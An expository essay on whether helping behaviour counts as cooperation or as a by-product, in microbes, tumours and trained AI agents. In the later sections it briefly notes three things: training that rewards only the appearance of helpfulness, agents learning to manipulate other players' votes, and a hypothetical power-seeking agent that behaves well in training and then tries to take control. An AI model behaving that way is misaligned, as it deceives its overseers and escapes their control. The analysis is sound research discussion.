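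Most direct surveys find that positive interactions between microbes are rare, but they are biased towards that result. They leave out bacteria that can't grow alone, which are the ones most likely to depend on others, and they often use rich food, which should favour competition. Experiments with natural communities have also found more positive interactions in harsher conditions, so a survey done in mild lab conditions could underestimate mutual benefit.

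Surveys that measure only growth cannot estimate cooperation in the selection sense. Hesse and O'Brien explain that biologists would also need comparable isolates that don't help, to tell whether the helpers produce more than they otherwise would. Such isolates are hard to find in nature. Cooperation between species is probably much rarer than mutual benefit between them, because help that diverts resources from the helper's own growth needs a large enough return, while leaked by-products need none. Cooperation within species may be common, because so many bacteria live beside their own clones.

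### Tumour cells that share growth factors

Cancer researchers use the same terms less consistently. Capp, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells*, adopt the selection definition and say that it excludes fortuitous mutual benefits. But the first explanation they discuss for cooperation in tumours is by-product mutualism, which Robert Axelrod and colleagues had proposed. In one version, two lines of tumour cells each release a growth factor that the other lacks, so both multiply as neither could alone. In another, some cells release a substance that makes new blood vessels grow, and the vessels also bring oxygen to cells that didn't release the substance.

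Capp and colleagues recognise that these exchanges don't require an evolved cooperative trait, since each line may just be adapting to surroundings that include the other. By their definition, therefore, by-product mutualism explains why tumour cells appear to cooperate rather than how cooperation evolved.

They also doubt that complex forms of reciprocity could evolve in most tumours, which last at most a few thousand cell generations and die with the patient. Simple changes might still be possible, since *E. coli* began giving away galactose within 280 generations. Knowing whether a growth factor is a free by-product or costly to release could help researchers predict what a tumour will do. Cells gain nothing by withholding a free by-product, but if release is costly, cheats can spread, and Capp and colleagues suggest that they might even drive the cooperating cells to extinction.

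## Cooperation in trained artificial agents

Trained artificial agents can also provide by-product benefits. An agent that gathers food for itself in a simulated world may leave more for others, much as an elephant's dung feeds beetles. People cannot rerun the evolution of elephants, but they write the rule that rewards the agent, so they can change that rule and train the agent again.

### How training resembles selection

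In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a numerical reward for the results. The agent is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. The learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to make an action more likely if it brought more reward than the agent usually gets in that situation, and less likely if it brought less.

Suppose an agent shares food with probability p. In the simplest version of this process, each round of training changes the agent's log-odds of sharing, log(p/(1 − p)), in proportion to:

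p(1 − p) × (reward for sharing − reward for not sharing)

If p is instead the proportion of sharers in a large asexual population, and fitness replaces reward, the change in p over one generation is proportional to the same expression. Both processes need variation. If p is zero, no sharing occurs, so neither process can increase p.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes natural selection and many learning algorithms in one general form:

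Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here Δθ is the change in an agent's parameters or in a population's average traits. The force f is the slope of performance, M rescales the step in each direction, b covers effects such as momentum, and ξ is noise. In natural selection, M describes how the traits vary in the population. The equation also holds for a single set of parameters without a population.

The equation is a way of dividing up change, as Frank says, so it can't show that training and evolution are alike in other respects. Grimmer (*Direct From Darwin*, 2026) objects that the equation classifies algorithms without identifying an evolutionary process that could carry them out. Grimmer proves that stochastic gradient descent, a standard training method, faithfully simulates asexual evolution when the right kind of noise represents genetic drift. The same is true of Adam, another widely used method, after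 a change to its momentum term.

Training needs to resemble natural selection only loosely for the by-product question to apply. Both make behaviour more common because of its consequences, so it makes sense to ask whether training reinforced an action at least partly because it benefited another agent. West and colleagues wrote their definition for organisms, so applying it to training is an inference.

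### Where the resemblance ends

Designers can reward an agent for anything they can measure, including another agent's success. For example, they can set an agent's reward to its own payoff plus w times its partner's. An act that lowers the agent's payoff by c and raises its partner's by b then increases the agent's reward whenever wb > c. This is Hamilton's rule with w in place of relatedness, but w doesn't depend on shared genes or a return benefit. Designers can set it to 1 even for agents that have nothing in common and never meet again.

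*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes training as a form of artificial selection, but notes that mutations are random, while training adjusts a network in the direction that reduces its errors. This difference matters less here because the selection definition concerns why a behaviour became common, not how the first variants arose.

Training also doesn't need a population, and having one can change the result. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, model copies of an agent that either complete a task or follow a rule of conduct. In each generation, the environment rewards one of these actions, and only the copies that chose it reproduce. Suppose it rewards the task 80 per cent of the time. A single agent maximises its average reward by always doing the task, but a population that did so would die out the first time the environment rewarded following the rule.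 The population grows fastest in the long run if 80 per cent of the copies do the task and the rest follow the rule, although a copy is then rewarded only 68 per cent of the time.

The two processes can also lead to different results when partners are identical. Suppose two copies of an agent play the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each acts with probability one half. If one copy's probability of acting rises slightly, that copy loses 1.5 times the increase and its partner gains 3.5 times the increase. Under selection among genotypes that always meet their own clones, both effects matter, because a genotype that acts more often also has a partner that acts more often. The net gain is 2 times the increase, so acting spreads. An algorithm that credits each copy only with the results of its own choices includes only the loss of 1.5. In Hamilton's terms, relatedness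 is 1 in the first process and 0 in the second.

Experiments with very different tasks fit this calculation. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, André and Nolfi (2016) evolved simulated robots that foraged in pairs. Robots sometimes got stuck, and a partner could free them sooner by giving up some foraging time. The robots evolved to seek out and free stuck partners in ten runs where partners were clones, but to avoid them in ten runs where partners were random. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play against copies of themselves. The algorithm credited each copy with its own reward, and the copies learned to be greedy. Neither paper compares evolution with this kind of training, so explaining the difference by relatedness is an inference.

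Language models add another complication because they usually go through several kinds of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in existing text. Developers then often use reinforcement learning with a reward model, a second network that stands in for human reviewers. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) uses these processes to define what counts as success for a model. But *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) argues that it is hard to find a function directed at the outside world in pretraining, where the task is usually just to supply missing words.

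Both papers are about meaning, but the point seems to apply to cooperation too. A model may share because people in its training text share, and pretraining doesn't reward it for benefiting anyone. Later training could reward it for this if reviewers approve of answers because they help users. It could also reward answers that merely look helpful.

Later training can also weaken what an agent learned earlier. In Brennan and colleagues' model, an agent that learned a rule of conduct from human rewards moves back towards pursuing the task when its new environment rewards only the task. If the agent keeps all its experience, a longer period of human training takes proportionally more task-only training to reverse. An agent with a limited memory loses the rule more easily.

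### Three earlier experiments

In *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2019) built a game in which simulated herbivores eat shrubs. Different types of shrub suppress one another's growth. An animal gets a larger reward for each shrub if it keeps eating the same type, up to a maximum of 250 in one version, but the reward drops back to 1 when it switches. Animals therefore get more reward by specialising. A specialist also removes shrubs that suppress the other types, which leaves more food for the animals that eat those types.

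Each animal is rewarded only for what it eats, which on its own looks like by-product mutualism. The researchers also let groups of animals move between simulated islands according to how much they earned there, so the recipient's gain comes back to the actor. If animals that eat type A make an island better for those that eat type B, more B-eaters arrive and clear more B shrubs, which helps the A-eaters.

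This return probably does little to reinforce specialising, because the new animals arrive in later episodes of the game and the algorithm adjusts behaviour according to rewards within an episode. A well-fed B-eater might clear more shrubs within the same episode, but all the A-eaters nearby would share the benefit. Leibo and colleagues didn't measure either effect. Since an animal gains directly from eating one type, by-product mutualism is still the best description.

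Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, let the agents' rewards evolve. In one game, five players collect apples, which stop growing unless somebody leaves the orchard to clean the water supply. Cleaning earns nothing directly. Each agent learned from its own apples and penalties plus a bonus, which a small "reward network" calculated from the rewards of all five players. A process resembling natural selection then kept and altered the more successful reward networks.

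The agents' learned behavior depended on how the outer process measured success. The group earned almost nothing when agents met random partners and each had its own reward network, evaluated by that agent's return. When all five shared a network evaluated by the group's total return, they kept the water clean and did well. In this version, the other agents' gains could reinforce cleaning through the bonus the network set, and they also helped to select that network. Cleaning therefore meets the selection definition, even though the outer process still evaluated the rest of each agent by that agent's own return.

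Individual reward networks also worked well when the researchers grouped agents that had recently cleaned a lot. Grouping without reward networks didn't help, probably because cleaning brought an agent better partners only in later episodes, too late for the learning algorithm to link that benefit to the cleaning. The outer process could take the benefit into account because it evaluated agents over many episodes.

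*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) describes agents called Reciprocators, which get a bonus for returning a partner's help or harm. A Reciprocator keeps a balance of how much each has raised or lowered the other's expected reward. Its bonus is this balance multiplied by the effect of its latest action on the partner. If the partner has given 2 units more than it has received, helping it by 1 unit earns a bonus of 2. If the partner has done 2 units of net harm, harming it by 1 unit also earns a bonus of 2, because both numbers are negative.

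The Reciprocator is rewarded for helping some partners and hurting others. Zhou and colleagues wanted this reward to steer partners towards behaviour that benefits both sides, and it often did. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners playing each other averaged −1.98. When an ordinary learner played a Reciprocator, the learner averaged −1.06 and the Reciprocator −1.03.

In some runs, however, the Reciprocator alternated between cooperation and exploitation. Once its partner became predictable, the bonus shrank and the Reciprocator's direct payoff became the main influence on its behavior, so it began to defect. The partner then defected more too, which restored the bonus and the Reciprocator's cooperation. This suggests that the direct payoff wasn't enough to keep the Reciprocator cooperating.

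The ordinary learner's reward included only its own payoff, but it learned to cooperate because the Reciprocator repaid its help. That help therefore counts as cooperation under the selection definition. So the reward rule alone isn't enough to tell whether an agent's help is a by-product.

### Language models with individual and shared rewards

Piche and colleagues compared individual and shared rewards in a game called Trust-and-Split. Two players divide ten coins in each round. Each coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, assigned at random, and the players can message each other before claiming coins. If both claim everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, or 27.5 on average. If the player who values the coins less claims none, the other gets all ten, worth 100, so each player averages 50 over many rounds.

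Models that learned from their own rewards claimed all the coins and averaged 27.5. Models that learned from the sum of both players' rewards averaged 49.9 with one another. But they were easy to exploit, and got only 17.5 against greedy models, which got 50.6.

A third method, Advantage Alignment, reinforces actions that benefit the partner if the agent itself has recently done better than expected, and discourages them if it has done worse. Models trained this way averaged 41.6 with one another. Against greedy models they averaged 26.2, while the greedy models got 30.0. When Piche and colleagues removed the part of the method that takes account of the partner, every run became greedy, and the average reward in a repeated prisoner's dilemma fell from 2.96 to 1.0. Even with the complete method, two of eight runs ended in greedy play.

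The researchers also trained a new model against a fixed opponent, using only the model's own reward. It learned to exploit a version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B that used little reasoning, but to cooperate with a model trained with Advantage Alignment. Helping that model became the best way for the learner to increase its own reward, as it had for the Reciprocator's partner.

Rewarding an agent for affecting others doesn't necessarily reward it for helping them. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) describes agents trained on games such as Avalon, in which players have hidden roles. The agents became particularly good at inferring roles and predicting decisions. They also learned to influence other players' votes when the reward explicitly measured that influence, which might well leave those players worse off.

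### A retraining test

Researchers could test whether help is a by-product by training new agents in the same world with rewards that don't depend on the benefit to others. If the agents still learn to help, their own gain is enough to explain it. If they don't, the benefit to others was probably needed for them to learn it. Piche and colleagues came close to this test when they compared summed rewards with individual ones. They weren't testing a definition of cooperation, so using their comparison this way is an inference.

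Removing the partner's payoff from an agent's reward may not remove every return the agent gets from helping. The partner could still repay the agent within a game, learn to treat it better in later games or, as on Leibo and colleagues' islands, become more common. Developers can also provide a return. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that developers test models before releasing them and change the training if they don't like the results. A model's kindness to others could therefore help it survive even if no reward measured kindness.

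Researchers could block these routes by using partners whose actions and numbers came from recordings of other runs, and by choosing which agents to keep without looking at how the partners fared. They would also need to check that the original agents were responding to others. André and Nolfi checked this by making the stuck partner invisible. The probability that a robot with clone partners would free the stuck partner at each time step fell from about 0.15 to 0.04, so most of the help wasn't accidental.

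Researchers could start with untrained agents to test whether help would arise without the benefit to others, or continue training already helpful agents to test whether their help would last. When André and Nolfi started with robots that always helped and gave them unrelated partners, helping quickly declined.

Both versions can mislead. An agent that shares 99.9 per cent of the time rarely tries anything else. By the formula above, its log-odds of sharing change about 250 times more slowly than those of an agent that shares half the time, so it could keep helping through a long period of retraining that no longer rewards help. Untrained agents have the opposite problem, because they may never discover a complicated behaviour that would be rewarded. André and Nolfi's robots didn't evolve reciprocity by themselves, but reciprocators survived when the researchers bred them artificially and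 kept adding them to the population. Turning a selfish robot into an efficient reciprocator took at least 15 mutations.

The test is most useful for predicting what agents will do when helping themselves no longer helps others. Suppose Leibo and colleagues' herbivores could get more reward by eating a shrub that sheltered their neighbours' food. If their specialising helped neighbours only as a by-product, retrained herbivores should eat the shrub, to their neighbours' loss. Agents that learn from everyone's total reward should leave it alone if eating it would reduce their neighbours' reward by more than it raised their own.

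Overdetermined selection limits what the test can show, since an agent's own gain and the benefit to others may each be enough. Training agents with each source of reward on its own would reveal some of these cases:

| Why the original agents help | Help with only their own gain rewarded | Help with only others' gain rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own gain is enough | Yes | No |
| Only the others' gain is enough | No | Yes |
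| Either is enough | Yes | Yes |
| Both are needed | No | No |

Even this can miss a return benefit's contribution to learning. In the earlier example, the return raised an act's net gain from 0.2 to 0.7. Only the direct gain was enough by itself, so the act belongs in the first row. But in the simple learning formula, the return makes helping develop three and a half times as fast. Researchers should therefore compare how fast and how much agents learn to help, as well as whether they help at the end.

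### Intentions, training and present behaviour

Philosophers disagree about what gives a manufactured object its function. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists accounts based on designers' intentions, users' practices, an object's role in a larger system, and its history of selection and use. Each of these could also be used to decide whether an agent cooperates.

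Designers' intentions are a poor guide to whether trained agents cooperate, because training can produce something else. Piche and colleagues note that greed can arise without anyone intending it, just because different agents learn from their own rewards. Designers might also hope for cooperation but reward only the appearance of it. Intentions matter when they affect training, for instance if developers discard models that treat others badly. But the discarding is then part of the training history, so there is no need to count the intention separately.

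A model's present behaviour is much easier to observe than its training history. The benchmark *CoopEval* (2026), for example, compares how well six language models cooperate in social dilemmas under different arrangements for encouraging cooperation. Someone choosing a model for such a setting may need to know only how it behaves there. Behaviour is also the only evidence outsiders have if a company keeps its training methods secret.

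Two agents that behave identically in training may behave differently later. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* gives the example of one agent whose goal is reward and another whose goal is long-term power. Both may do whatever earns the most reward during training, but the second may try to take control once it has an opportunity.

Training history doesn't fully solve this problem either, because the same rewards can produce both kinds of system. In Trust-and-Split, for instance, a game of rock, paper, scissors decides who values the coins more. A model trained on summed rewards might have learned to give coins to whoever values them more, or just to whoever has the winning hand. If the rules changed so that the winning hand made coins worth less, the two versions would behave differently. Both would still count as cooperating under the selection definition, which doesn't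 depend on motives.

The selection definition should therefore be applied by looking at training history, which determines whether the recipient's benefit helped produce the behaviour. If a model was trained in several stages, it makes sense to specify the stage in which the benefit had this effect. A model might first share because it imitates people and later keep sharing because its partners share in return, in which case its sharing would count as cooperation only because of the second stage.

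If a model's parameters stay fixed after training, its behaviour can also continue without further selection to maintain it. If its partners then stop giving it anything in return, the model resembles the island shrubs that fed ants without benefiting, except that its sharing need not decline until somebody retrains or replaces it. A definition based on training history would still count the sharing as cooperation.
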